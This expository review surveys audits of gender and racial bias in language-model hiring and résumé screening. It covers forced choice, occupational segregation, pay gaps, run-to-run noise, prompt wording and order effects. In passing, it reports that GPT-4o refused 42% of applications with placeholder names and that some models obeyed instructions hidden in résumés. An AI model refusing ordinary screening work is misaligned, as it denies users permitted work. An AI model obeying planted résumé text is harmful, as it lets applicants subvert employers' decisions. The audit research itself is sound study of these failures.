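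Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B a job title and a list of eight first names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The prompt included no résumés, only a statement that the candidates had similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. GPT-3.5 chose white men's names most often in another 10 occupations, and Llama 3 in another 5.

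This preference for women was less uniform than the one Rozado found. Of the 30 occupations that Nghiem and colleagues matched to American employment data, 15 were mostly male and 15 mostly female. GPT-3.5 chose women's names more often in 14 of the mostly female occupations but in only 9 of the mostly male ones. The figures for Llama 3 were 14 and 8.

Most newer models have not shown a preference for White names. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of 14 models to show it, and Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of Nghiem's second model, had no reliable racial gap. Post-training may explain part of the change, since developers had fine-tuned Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models mainly for tasks such as search. But it cannot explain all of it, because the pre-trained models in Wang, Shen and Thaler's study already slightly preferred Black candidates.

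### Race and gender together

A small average racial gap can hide opposite effects among men and women. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored Black candidates only 0.074 points lower than White candidates overall. Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men. Black women scored 0.379 points higher than White men and White women 0.223 points higher, so Black women scored 0.156 points higher than White women. With a cut-off of 80, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely than White men to advance.

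The researchers split their 20 entry-level positions into halves by their share of women, and GPT-3.5 scored women higher in both. It also scored Black men lower both in jobs with many Black workers and in jobs with few. The researchers' summary for VoxDev adds four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men.

Wang, Shen and Thaler did not find this combination. In their post-trained models, the effects of race and gender simply added up, so Black men had an advantage over White men. Their models are mostly newer, and their résumés stated race outright instead of implying it through a name. Either difference could explain the conflict.

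### Whether forced choice creates the pattern

The studies by Rozado and by Wang, Shen and Thaler cover the most occupations, but both made the model pick one of two candidates. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large share of picks, and in Chen and Xiao's audit the apparent gap disappeared when the model could declare a tie.

Rozado's data show that forcing the models to choose amplified their preference for women somewhat. If the ratings follow a bell curve and the models simply chose the higher-rated résumé, a standardised rating difference of 0.09 would give women at most about 54% of the picks. Women got 56.9%, so the forced choice nearly doubled their lead over an even split. The ratings may also understate the preference, because an average of about 8.6 out of 10 leaves little room for higher scores.

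Research on other tasks supports the idea that comparison amplifies bias. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that models evaluating written text favoured superficial features, such as length and an authoritative tone, more strongly when they compared two texts than when they rated each one alone. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. The models kept choosing winners even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, with no significant difference overall.

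But amplification does not explain why the models favour women, because a forced choice can only enlarge a preference that already exists. A model that broke ties at random would pick men and women equally often, and Rozado swapped the names between résumés, so any preference for a particular résumé would cancel out. Rozado also argues that close comparisons are realistic because employers often end up with a few finalists who have similar qualifications. That argument applies to a final choice between two people, but not to a first screening in which many applicants can advance.

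Audits that evaluate one candidate at a time provide better evidence. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés from the JobFair collection into the standard Japanese format and gave each one men's and women's names. Five models scored them from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average, or 0.22 standard deviations of the within-pair differences. The gap was similar in finance (0.23 standard deviations) and healthcare (0.19), and it favoured women for all four roles tested (finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse). Llama 3.3 70B was the only model without a significant gap.

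In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, for a yes-or-no hiring decision on each résumé. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men. Gao and colleagues also asked for yes-or-no decisions and found that most models released since 2024 favour women. The preference for women is therefore unlikely to result from forcing models to choose between candidates.

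Studies in which models evaluated each candidate separately do not establish that one group is favoured in nearly every occupation. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested four roles, An and colleagues compared two halves of a list of 20 roles, and Gao and colleagues did not report results by occupation. The evidence that the same group is favoured across dozens of occupations still comes mainly from studies that made the model choose between candidates, which cover more kinds of work.

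A model can also favour women when deciding whom to hire but men when setting pay. Most of the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested were more willing to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. Nghiem and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they added biographies and asked for a salary. In nearly all the occupations with a significant gap, offers were lower for women's names, by an average of 0.73% with GPT-3.5 and 1.17% with Llama 3.

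### Whether stated demographics exaggerate the effect

The résumés in Wang, Shen and Thaler's study stated the applicant's race, gender and disability status in a block near the top. American résumés do not normally do this, so the cue was unusually strong.

Stating a candidate's gender explicitly seems to make only a modest difference. When Rozado added a line that did so, the share of women picked rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. Names alone had already produced more than three-quarters of women's lead over men.

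The measured effect of race may depend more on how the prompt conveys it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, including job offers, loans and visas. The model favoured Black people over White people when the prompt stated their race. When only a name suggested race, the advantage was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Wang, Shen and Thaler's estimate for Black candidates could therefore be too high for ordinary résumés.

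Newer models can still favour Black candidates without such a statement, as seven of the models in Gao and colleagues' audit did on the basis of names alone. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on one candidate at a time. With a simple prompt, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added details about the company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even though every prompt included a warning against bias. All the résumés came from information technology, so the study cannot show whether the bias runs in the same direction in other fields.

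Researchers cannot use names to make the same check for disability. An applicant might reveal a disability through an award, a volunteer role or a gap in employment, and a model might respond differently to each. The comparison résumés in Wang, Shen and Thaler's study were also unusual because they included a statement that the applicant had no disability. The estimated penalty of about 6% is therefore for applicants who state directly whether they have a disability, and it may not apply to those whose résumés only hint at one.

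## Studies in which the favoured gender depends on the occupation

Other studies find that language models favour men in occupations where most workers are men, and women in occupations where most workers are women. The usual explanation is that the models learn from text about a labour market divided by gender and reproduce that division. If so, women's result minus men's should be negative in occupations with few women and rise with the share of women until it becomes positive.

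### Human employers

The same idea has a long history in research on human employers. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, collected 57 correspondence audits that randomly assigned a gender to fictitious applicants. The results seemed contradictory, with women doing better in 37 of the studies and men in the rest. On average, women had a small advantage of 1.2 percentage points.

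Galos and Coppock suspected that the studies disagreed because they had sampled different jobs. They split each study by occupation, which gave 298 separate gaps, and looked up the share of women in each occupation, in the same country and year where possible. They then fitted a line through the gaps, giving more weight to the precise ones:

women's callback rate − men's callback rate = −3.02 + 8.15 × share of women

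The gap is in percentage points and the share runs from 0 to 1. The line predicts a gap of −2.2 points where 10% of workers are women, zero where 37% are (3.02 ÷ 8.15), and +4.3 points where 90% are. The slope has a standard error of 1.50, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It stayed between 7.5 and 8.7 when the researchers adjusted for differences between countries, years or studies.

Individual occupations can fall far from the line, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points around it even after removing sampling error. If these deviations are normally distributed, women would still be favoured in roughly a quarter of occupations that are 10% women, and men in about one in nine of those that are 90% women.

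Most studies are too small to show the trend on their own. Galos and Coppock could estimate a slope within 37 of the studies, and it was statistically significant in only seven. A language-model audit that covers only a handful of occupations could just as easily miss a similar trend.

The researchers think that whatever keeps women out of an occupation also affects how employers treat women's applications. They do not claim that the share of women itself causes the bias. They also did not adjust for the employer, which matters because when Kline and colleagues did so in their experiment, the differences between occupations largely disappeared.

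Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, found a similar pattern within the United States. Their 37 audits, with 243,202 applications, showed no significant gender gap on average, but an occupation's gender composition predicted the direction of bias. They object to pooling countries with different labour markets, as Galos and Coppock did. This objection barely weakens the earlier result, because the slope was almost the same (8.33) after adjusting for country.

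*On the trajectory of discrimination* combined 85 field audits of human hiring from 1976 to 2020. It found that bias against women had declined while bias against men had stayed stable, according to PsyPost's *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time*. A model trained on decades of text could therefore reproduce older hiring biases rather than current ones.

### "Automating inequality?"

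The clearest evidence that language models follow this pattern comes from *Automating inequality?*, which researchers at Bocconi University published in PNAS in November 2026. They studied the increasingly common situation in which one model writes an applicant's résumé and another evaluates it.

In Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, 35,280 in total. The researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt. They separated the writing stage from the screening stage because a model could write a weaker résumé for a woman or give a lower score to an equally good one, and an employer would see the same result either way.

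After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender with 81% accuracy, so deleting names and pronouns before screening would not make these résumés anonymous.

At the screening stage, the average gap between women and men was close to zero but varied by occupation. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, gives the main figures in a comment for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026).

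| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Score, all occupations together | Almost no gap |
| Score, most segregated occupations | About 2.7% lower for the gender in the minority |
| Chance of passing the first screening where under 10% of workers are women | 4.8 percentage points lower for women |
| Recommended pay | 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 a month on $5,000 |
| Score after an instruction to be neutral | Almost no improvement |
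| Score after an instruction to favour women | Overcorrection of more than 20% |

The 2.7% difference in score corresponds to a larger gap in pass rates, of 4.8 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gap requires a standardised difference of at least 0.12. The minimum applies if about half of the candidates passed, and a stricter or more lenient cut-off would imply a larger difference. An effect of 0.12 is still small by the usual labels. It is close in size to the 0.09 that Rozado found when models rated résumés separately, but in the opposite direction.

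The 4.8-point gap is larger than the 2 to 3 points that Galos and Coppock's line predicts for human employers in such occupations, but the two figures are not directly comparable because human employers reject most applicants.

Carrasco Farré goes a little too far in suggesting that an AI system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular profession. If the gap runs from negative to positive as the share of women rises, it must be close to zero in some occupations in between. Bot Mutiny also describes a disadvantage for women in some male-dominated occupations and an advantage in some female-dominated ones, so the pattern has exceptions.

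Sixty résumés are too few to measure the gap for one model in one occupation. If the researchers screened each résumé once, half of the résumés were for women, and half of the candidates passed, the standard error of an occupation's gap in pass rates would be about 13 points for one model and about 5 points for all six models together. Even without any bias, the measured gaps in the 98 occupations would then differ by several points, so a ranking of occupations would be mostly noise. A trend across all 98, or an average over the occupations with the fewest women, can be much more precise. The errors would be smaller if the researchers screened each résumé under both genders.

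Instructing the models to be neutral left most of the bias in place, while instructing them to favour women changed scores by more than seven times the bias in the most segregated occupations. An employer who tried to correct the models this second way could replace a small disadvantage for women with a large one for men. Giving the models more specific details of education and experience was more useful. This reduced some of the differences in the generated résumés, but did not remove every difference in the evaluations.

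Averaged across occupations, women received lower pay recommendations than men even though their scores were about the same. Nghiem and colleagues found pay gaps of a similar size. The largest gaps in the audit by Gerszberg and colleagues were much wider. Some models recommended about 89 cents for a woman for every dollar for a man, although models in that audit were up to three times as likely to hire the woman. A model's preference for hiring women is therefore of little use in predicting the pay it will recommend for them.

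The near-zero average is less certain than the occupational pattern. Elass (2024) registered the experiment in May 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, planning to use 45,000 résumés that gave the applicant's gender as female, as male or not at all. By that December, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) had reported in a seminar abstract that the models discriminated against women, particularly in male-dominated occupations, and more so when the models both wrote and screened the applications. The occupational pattern also appears in the published version, but the overall disadvantage for women does not. Changes in the models, the occupations or the analysis could explain this difference.

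### 332,044 Indian job advertisements

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested the same idea without résumés. They gave six small open models each of 332,044 English-language advertisements from an Indian government job portal. The prompt described "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" as equally qualified and asked which one the employer should interview. It gave no other information about them, so the answer could depend only on the advertisement, the gender and the order of the two names.

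The main measure is the female callback rate, the share of clear recommendations that went to "Ms. X". An even split would be 50%. The researchers also repeated the test with the candidates' order reversed.

| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
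| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's study, three of the six models favour women in both orders, two favour men in both, and Ministral's choice depends almost entirely on the order. These results do not support the abstract's claim that most models tend to favour men. All six models received the same advertisements, so the labour market behind them cannot explain why one model picks women in 18% of cases and another in 93%.

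The evidence on occupations is more consistent. The researchers studied Llama 3.1 in the most detail because its callback rate hardly changed with the order. They sorted the advertisements into the broad groups of the American Standard Occupational Classification.

| Occupational group | Llama 3.1's female callback rate |
|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 31.2% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 31.3% |
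| Production | 35.7% |
| Community and social service | 46.6% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 47.7% |
| Personal care and service | 49.8% |

The order of the groups fits the stereotypes, and the share of women Llama 3.1 picks differs by almost 19 points between construction and personal care. But the model favours men in all of these groups, though only slightly in personal care.

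The researchers compared how strongly the models sorted men and women into different jobs. They adjusted each model's cut-off so that women received half of the callbacks, then computed an index of dissimilarity, the share of women's callbacks that would have to move to other occupations to match the distribution of men's. The index is 0% if men and women have the same distribution across occupations and 100% if they never share an occupation. It ranged from about 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma.

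Very little of this sorting is due to chance. Random choices would not split every occupation evenly, so even a model that ignored the job would get an index above zero. With this many advertisements and 867 detailed occupations, however, chance would produce an index of at most about 4%. After the adjustment, a model favours women in exactly half of all advertisements, so any sorting by occupation must put women ahead in some occupations and men ahead in others. The adjusted results therefore show how strongly a model sorts, but not whether its preference would reverse between occupations in ordinary use.

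Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared the models' choices with employers' stated preferences. In about 2% of the advertisements, the employer explicitly asked for a man or a woman. Llama 3.1 recommended a woman for 90% of the advertisements requesting one and a man for 87% of those requesting a man. Across the broad occupational groups, the correlation between its female callback rate and the share of advertisements requesting women was 0.84. The sorting of women and men into different occupations remained when the researchers excluded advertisements with an explicit request, so these requests don't fully explain it.

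The match was weaker across the detailed occupations, with a correlation of 0.48. Some of that drop is probably noise, since only 3,338 advertisements asked for a woman, or about four per detailed occupation. For individual words, the correlation between Llama 3.1's associations with women and those of employers was only 0.095. Llama 3.1 associated writing and career counselling with women and most technical skills with men, as one might expect, but it also associated cooking and hospitality with men. It seems to have learned a broad division between men's and women's work without learning many of these employers' particular preferences.

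The results for wages depend heavily on the cut-off. When it was adjusted so that women received half of the callbacks, five of the six models recommended women for lower-paid jobs than men. The pay difference was about 9% for Granite and Llama 3.1, but more than 50% for Ministral. Llama 3 recommended women for jobs paying about 16% more. Without the adjustment, Ministral also recommended women for better-paid jobs, but it did so in only about 4,600 advertisements, most of which had probably asked for a woman. Neither of Ministral's results therefore reliably shows how it treats women in general.

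For Llama 3.1, the pay difference disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs within the same occupation and state. The model steered women towards lower-paid occupations, not towards lower-paid vacancies within each occupation.

The overall preference also changed easily when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 to answer with a particular personality. Its female callback rate fell to 11% for a disagreeable persona and rose to 95% for one open to new experiences. The strength of the occupational sorting also varied, with an adjusted index of about 14% for the disagreeable persona and 32% for the open one, compared with 25% for the original prompt.

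### GPT-4o and the Mexican labour market

Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, tested GPT-4o on six occupations in Mexico. They used a program to assemble CVs from common Mexican names, real employers, and schools and skills suited to each job. GPT-4o scored 14,100 CVs, 2,350 per occupation, from 1 to 10 in batches of ten. The researchers then changed the first name and the stated gender on every CV, shuffled the CVs into new batches and asked for new scores.

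The first two columns of numbers below show how the average score changed after the switch. The last column combines them into a single gap, and a positive gap means a bias towards women.

| Occupation | Women's CVs relabelled as men's | Men's CVs relabelled as women's | Gap, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief financial officer | −0.106 | +0.073 | +0.09 |
| Software developer | −0.059 | +0.094 | +0.08 |
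| Truck driver | +0.151 | +0.066 | −0.04 |
| Nurse | −0.255 | +0.253 | +0.25 |
| Primary school teacher | −0.298 | +0.245 | +0.27 |
| Cleaning supervisor | −0.171 | +0.117 | +0.14 |

Combining the two columns is necessary because scores can change between rounds for reasons unrelated to gender. Truck drivers show why. Their scores rose after the switch whichever way the gender changed, so something raised scores in the second round by about 0.11 points:

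general shift = (0.151 + 0.066) ÷ 2 = 0.11

gap = (0.066 − 0.151) ÷ 2 = −0.04

The general shift is larger than the gap. The gap's standard error, calculated from the published intervals, is about 0.025, so the gap is 1.7 standard errors from zero and not significant at the 5% level. The other five gaps all favour women and are at least 3.7 standard errors from zero.

The data from Cruz and colleagues fit a general preference for women that becomes much weaker, and may disappear, in male-dominated jobs. Their text suggests a reversal instead. They write in their abstract that women's CVs gain from a man's name in traditionally masculine jobs, and in their introduction that men's CVs lose from a woman's name in truck driving and software development. In their table, however, men's CVs gained from a woman's name in both jobs.

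The gap does differ between occupations, however. It is 0.16 points larger for nurses than for chief financial officers, a difference of about five standard errors, and 0.12 points larger for software developers than for truck drivers, a difference of nearly four standard errors. These calculations treat the CVs as independent, but each prompt contained ten of them, so the true standard errors may be somewhat larger.

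The researchers also looked at the top 2% of CVs, as if choosing a very short shortlist. Women made up 74.5% of this group for nurses, 59.6% for chief financial officers and 46.8% for truck drivers. The top 2% is only about 47 CVs per occupation, so the standard error is around 7 percentage points. The nursing result is clearly above an even split, but the other two (28 and 22 women out of 47) could easily be chance.

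Cruz and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with people in Mexico. On average, it favoured women about as much as employers did, but it did not favour men for a senior finance job as students did. In an earlier correspondence audit there, women without a photograph on their CV received callbacks 12.09% of the time and men 9.85%. If the top 11% of CVs by GPT-4o's scores are treated as callbacks, the rates are almost the same, at 12.32% and 9.67%. In another experiment, 77.4% of 124 students picked a man as the best candidate for a financial manager, whereas women made up 56% of the CVs that GPT-4o scored in the top quarter for chief financial officer.

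A further test told GPT-4o to consider only merit and treat gender as irrelevant. The gaps became smaller in some occupations but did not disappear, which fits the weak effect of neutral instructions in *Automating inequality?*

### Level and slope

These results are easier to compare with the finding of a uniform preference for women if each study's results are split into two parts:

gap = level + slope × share of women

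The level is the gap in an occupation with no women, and the slope is how far the gap moves in women's favour as their share rises from 0 to 100%. Galos and Coppock's line has a level of −3.02 and a slope of 8.15, so the favoured gender changes from men to women where women make up 37% of the occupation. If employers gave every woman an additional 5 points, the slope would stay the same, but the gap would run from about +2 to +10 and women would be ahead in every occupation. If they instead gave every man an additional 6 points, men would be ahead in every occupation.

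Two studies can therefore agree on how occupation matters and still disagree on whether the favoured gender changes.

| Study | How the model learned the gender | Average preference | Where women do better | Favoured gender changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, 22 models | Name | Women | Occupations with more women | No |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler, 20 post-trained models | Statement | Women | No significant trend with the share of women | Not in the fitted trend |
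| *Automating inequality?*, six models | Name or statement | Near zero | Occupations with more women | Yes |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, Llama 3.1 | "Mr." or "Ms." | Men | Groups where more employers request women | Not in the groups above |
| Cruz and colleagues, GPT-4o | Name and statement | Women | Nursing and primary teaching | Perhaps for truck drivers |

In four of the five studies, women do better in jobs associated with women. The studies disagree mostly about the average preference for women or men, and the disagreement is largest in occupations with few women. Both positions predict an advantage for women in nursing or primary teaching.

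Even in male-dominated occupations, the studies' results differ less than their headline findings suggest. Rozado found a significant lead for women in every profession except carpenter, and Cruz and colleagues found one in every profession except truck driver. *Automating inequality?* found its 4.8-point disadvantage for women in occupations where fewer than one worker in ten is a woman. An audit that left out such occupations could find women ahead everywhere even if the model favoured men in construction trades.

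### Whether the pattern holds across models, countries and signals

GPT-4o favoured women in all three industries in JobFair, including construction, and in five of the six occupations in the Mexican study. Llama 3.1 8B's results varied more between studies. It favoured women by 0.84 percentage points in Gao and colleagues' audit but chose the man in 59% of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's advertisements. Gao and colleagues used American advertisements and profiles with names, and had the model judge one candidate at a time. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used Indian advertisements without profiles and made the model choose between a man and a woman. A model's average preference can thus depend on the test as well as the model.

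The country studied does not explain the difference between the two patterns. *Automating inequality?* used the American labour market as its reference, and so did Wang, Shen and Thaler, who found a general preference for women. The Mexican results are closer to that general preference. A stronger test would give a single model advertisements from several countries, for jobs whose gender mix differs between those countries. If the model reproduced each country's labour market, its preferences would change with the country.

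How gender is signalled does not separate the patterns either, because models have favoured women overall both when a name implied gender and when the résumé stated it. The signal can still affect the result within a study, as in *Automating inequality?*, where names and explicit statements did not always produce the same pattern. Cruz and colleagues changed the name and the stated gender together, so their experiment cannot show which one GPT-4o responded to.

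### Which differences in design could explain the disagreement

One plausible cause is the amount of information the models had about the candidate. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models had no résumés, so little besides stereotypes about the job could affect their answers. Nghiem and colleagues' models had no résumés either, and women's lead was less uniform there than in Rozado's study. Details of education and experience can also affect a model's choice, which may weaken the effect of the occupation.

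The wording of job advertisements may also affect which gender a model favours. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT's evaluations reproduced this framing. In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's data, the words in an advertisement predicted about half of the variation in Llama 3.1's probability of recommending a woman. A study that uses full advertisements may therefore find a stronger relationship between occupation and favoured gender than one that uses short or standardised descriptions, even with the same models and occupations.

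Post-training could explain differences in the level. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's comparison, it raised women's advantage in occupations with few women as well as in those with many. Developers train their models differently, and a model with a smaller increase could remain close to the human pattern. This would fit the wide range of averages among the six models in the Indian study, but nobody has tested whether it explains the near-zero average in *Automating inequality?*

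These explanations do not account for all the differences between studies. *Automating inequality?* and the studies by Rozado and by Wang, Shen and Thaler all used résumés and many occupations, but *Automating inequality?* found an average gap near zero, while the other two found one clearly in women's favour. Differences in the mix of occupations could account for some of this, but Rozado found women ahead in all 70 professions, so reweighting those professions could not bring the average down to zero. Wang, Shen and Thaler also found no significant trend with the share of women across 177 occupations, whereas the Bocconi researchers found that the gap changed direction across 98.

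The evidence on wages also conflicts. Women's advantage grew with an occupation's wage in Wang, Shen and Thaler's data, while most of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models recommended women for lower-paid jobs once the callbacks were equal. Both findings may hold, because Wang, Shen and Thaler controlled for the share of women in the occupation and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's simple comparison did not. Among occupations with the same share of women, a model could favour women more in the better-paid ones, but still recommend more women for low-paid jobs overall because most female-dominated occupations are low-paid.

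Testing the same models on the same résumés would resolve more of the disagreement than another large audit with a new design. The occupations would need to range from almost no women to almost no men, and the résumés would need to indicate gender by name in half of the pairs and by explicit statement in the other half. Researchers could then estimate how strongly each model favours one gender overall and how that preference changes with the share of women in an occupation. They could also check whether the favoured gender switches within the range of real occupations.

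## How task format and random variation produce small gaps

Even if researchers gave the same models a shared test, they would have to separate the effect of gender or race from everything else that changes a model's answers. Many of the gaps in these studies are small. Vohra and Ravikiran found one of 0.047 points out of 5, and Hoffstedde and colleagues found one of 0.162 points out of 10. Gaps that small can also appear when a researcher reruns or rewords a prompt, reorders the candidates, or uses different names or résumés.

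### Repeated runs of one prompt

A language model writes by choosing one word or word fragment after another, usually with some randomness. Researchers can set the model's "temperature" to zero so that it always chooses the most likely option. Answers can still vary, because servers may do the same arithmetic in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can change which option is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

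In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International signed up as an employer on two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, and sent the same CV to ten identical advertisements. *Humanless Resources?*, which the group published that July, reports that Talenteria scored one legal officer's CV anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and a technologist's CV from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal scored the technologist's CV more consistently, giving eight of the ten copies 28%, but it gave a version written by ChatGPT both 55% and 78% for the same job.

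Two of the ten legal officer scores were below 6. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes a later round in which the group told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. With such a rule, chance can determine whether the same person gets an interview. Talenteria also applied the rule inconsistently, rejecting two copies of the technologist's CV that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

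The group used only two people's CVs and did not vary race or gender, so its test measures noise rather than bias. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that AI scores may vary somewhat and pointed out that human reviewers also disagree about the same CV. The company has since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5, so the current product may behave differently.

Hoffstedde and colleagues measured the same kind of noise by accident. In one condition, software replaced every name with a placeholder, which made the men's and women's prompts identical. The temperature was zero, but the two scores still differed in 17% of pairs, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.572 points. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise:

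standard error from repeated runs = 0.572 ÷ √(number of pairs)

With ten pairs, the standard error is 0.18 points, larger than the 0.162-point gap the researchers found between men's and women's names. With the 2,976 pairs they used, it is about 0.01. So noise between runs cannot explain their result, but it could easily produce a gap of that size in an audit with ten résumés per occupation.

Researchers can reduce random variation by running each prompt several times and averaging the scores. Roy and colleagues called each model 20 times for every résumé, even though they had set the temperature to zero.

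### Wording and the question asked

The wording of a prompt affects how strict a model is and which qualities it looks for, and either can change a gap. Gerszberg and colleagues asked older models three separate questions about each of 120 résumés. The models rated the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decided whether to hire the candidate for one of a limited number of places, and proposed a salary. They preferred to hire women and generally rated them as better qualified, but most offered them lower pay. An audit that asked only one of these questions could therefore report a bias in either direction, depending on the question.

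Small additions to the prompt also changed the results. Asking for a reason made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, and a lower hiring rate can by itself change the size of a gap. Another addition told the models to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. When names signalled gender, this instruction strengthened the evidence of a hiring gap in five of the six models. For GPT-3.5, the p-value fell from 0.012 to far below one in a billion with the same number of résumés and names, so the instruction seems to have enlarged the gap.

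Gerszberg and colleagues' own measure of bias is the average of 1 − p over the comparisons between genders. It is less informative because it rises with the amount of data even if the gap stays the same. If a model ignored gender, p would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the measure would average about 0.5 instead of zero. Some of the changes they report between prompts could therefore be due to chance.

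*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) tested whether the preference for women depends on what the choice is for. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman for desirable outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and for undesirable ones, such as a layoff or an eviction. They picked the woman for 56.4% of the desirable outcomes, but the man for only 51.3% of the undesirable ones. If the models simply rated the women higher, they should have picked men for layoffs about as often as they picked women for promotions.

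Hoffstedde and colleagues wrote the prompts in Japanese and asked for a separate score for fit with Japanese workplace culture. Women hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, but the models scored women 0.141 points higher than men on cultural fit, close to their advantage in the overall evaluation.

Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender lowered the overall gap only from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change small enough to be chance. Removing the name reduced the women's advantage from 0.139 points to almost zero. The researchers left GPT-4o out of this second analysis because it refused 42% of the applications that had a placeholder instead of a name.

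Other audits found that wording made little difference. Vohra and Ravikiran's two rewordings changed the racial gap by no more than 0.02 points out of 5. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, found that racial and gender gaps stayed very small with weaker candidates, a casual prompt and language about cultural fit. With the casual prompt, however, it found a modest preference for candidates who seemed more experienced.

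An auditor cannot know beforehand whether a model is sensitive to wording, but can control for this by writing several versions of the prompt before collecting data and reporting the gap for each.

### The order of the candidates

An order effect can look like a preference for a group if that group comes first more often. Suppose a model always picks the first candidate when two seem equal, and the candidates in every audit pair are equally good. If women are first in 55% of the pairs, the model picks women 55% of the time and men 45%. The audit shows a gap of 10 percentage points in favour of women, although the model ignored gender. If women are first in half of the pairs, the gap is zero.

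Most models have a weaker order effect than this. If f is the share of pairs in which the woman comes first, and q is the share in which the model picks the first candidate, the false gap is:

women's share − men's share = (2f − 1) × (2q − 1)

The table applies this formula to an audit that lists women first 55% of the time. The last two rows use the order effects Rozado measured.

| Share of choices that go to the first candidate | False gap in favour of women |
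|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 points |
| 63.5% (Rozado's hiring study) | 2.7 points |
| 57.2% (Rozado's study of desirable outcomes) | 1.4 points |

Tossing a coin for the order of each pair can leave a small audit unbalanced. With 100 pairs, one gender will come first at least 55 times in more than a third of audits. Showing every pair in both orders puts each gender first equally often. Rozado recommends that employers who use models to compare candidates average several evaluations, with the candidates in random order each time.

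The direction of the order effect varies, so an auditor cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment. The models Rozado tested tended to favour the first candidate, while the four that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the last. Roy and colleagues used 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They built stronger and weaker versions of each by adding or removing qualifications, and 15 experts agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of their judgements.

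All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When it came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that an employer should test the whole set-up, including the prompt and the decision rule, for each job. They also found that some models obeyed instructions hidden in résumés, which is another reason to test more than the model itself.

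### The preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran

Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to test whether the format of a question could reverse a bias. In earlier work on charitable aid, Martin Lukk had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran specified their main test before collecting data, then sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these requests concerned hiring, lending or medical triage.

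The reversal did not appear. In hiring, the gap between Black and White applicants differed between the two formats by only 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. That interval is too wide to rule out a small reversal, so the researchers added more rankings, for hiring only. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first result. With the larger sample, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. The largest penalty in Lukk's rankings was 0.067 places, for Asian applicants.

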